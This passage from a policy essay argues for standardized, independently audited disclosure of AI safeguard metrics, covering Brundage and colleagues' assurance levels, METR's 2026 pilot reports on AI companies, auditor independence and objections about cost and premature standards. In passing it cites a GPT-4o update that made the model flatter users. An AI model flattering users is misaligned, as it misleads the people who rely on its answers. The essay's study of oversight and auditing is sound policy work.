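Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. The auditor's statement in the specimen should state its level of assurance, because readers might otherwise assume that an "audited" figure could not be fraudulent.

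The proposed auditors would also choose their own metrics as well as check the company's arithmetic. An accurate figure can still leave out the main problem, as OpenAI's user ratings did before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The auditors' findings would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. In the specimen, the statement could lapse if the company loosened the classifier's threshold or launched another product without the classifier.

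METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 shows how such an arrangement can work. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that none of them could veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response. The public report opened with a statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

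That statement is a good idea because it tells readers whether a redaction matters without revealing what it hides. But METR decided for itself what was important, and it acknowledged setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried to avoid prompting comparisons between the companies. Until a company approved its information for the report, it could have left the pilot without the public being told.

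METR probably had to accept these terms to get voluntary access, since it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. A legal duty could remove the option to leave quietly and set common rules for redactions. It wouldn't by itself make auditors independent if companies still chose and paid them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation.

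### Cost, box-ticking and premature standards

Companies would object to the cost. The specimen needs an independent count of traffic, trained reviewers, old logs and an outside auditor, and a company would need a similar specimen for each major safeguard. IFRS 18 does not change how companies measure profit, yet ESMA expects some of them to have to collect more detailed data and change their IT systems. But the laws in California and New York already apply most duties only to large developers, and a rule could start with one or two safeguards against the most serious harms. The standard measures should be compulsory from the start. If the requirements applied only to companies that volunteered a figure, as they do under Regulation G, a company could avoid the expense and embarrassment by not publishing one.

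A detailed rule can also turn into a box-ticking exercise. A legal commentary on Mondaq accused SEC staff of putting form over substance because they objected when a company gave its adjusted figure before the GAAP one, even in the same sentence. Prominence was among the most common subjects of the letters that Audit Analytics reviewed. The lawyers have a point, and an AI regulator could waste a lot of effort on the order of figures in a table. The best protection is to require information that is hard to supply with stock phrases. A company can reuse last year's paragraph about its commitment to safety, but it has to calculate a new coverage figure each quarter if an auditor is going to count the traffic.

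The most serious objection is that it is too early to standardize anything. Partnership on AI says that metrics for AI risks are at an early stage and that many of the risks don't suit numerical measurement. If a law specified today's test attacks, the test would soon be obsolete and companies would report perfect scores on it. Definitions of coverage and of the time taken to fix a problem should last much longer, because they don't depend on which attacks are current. A regulator could set those definitions now and let a technical body replace the test attacks regularly, with an overlap each time so that companies can restate their earlier results. International accounting standards had no common definition of operating profit for decades, and companies used their own.
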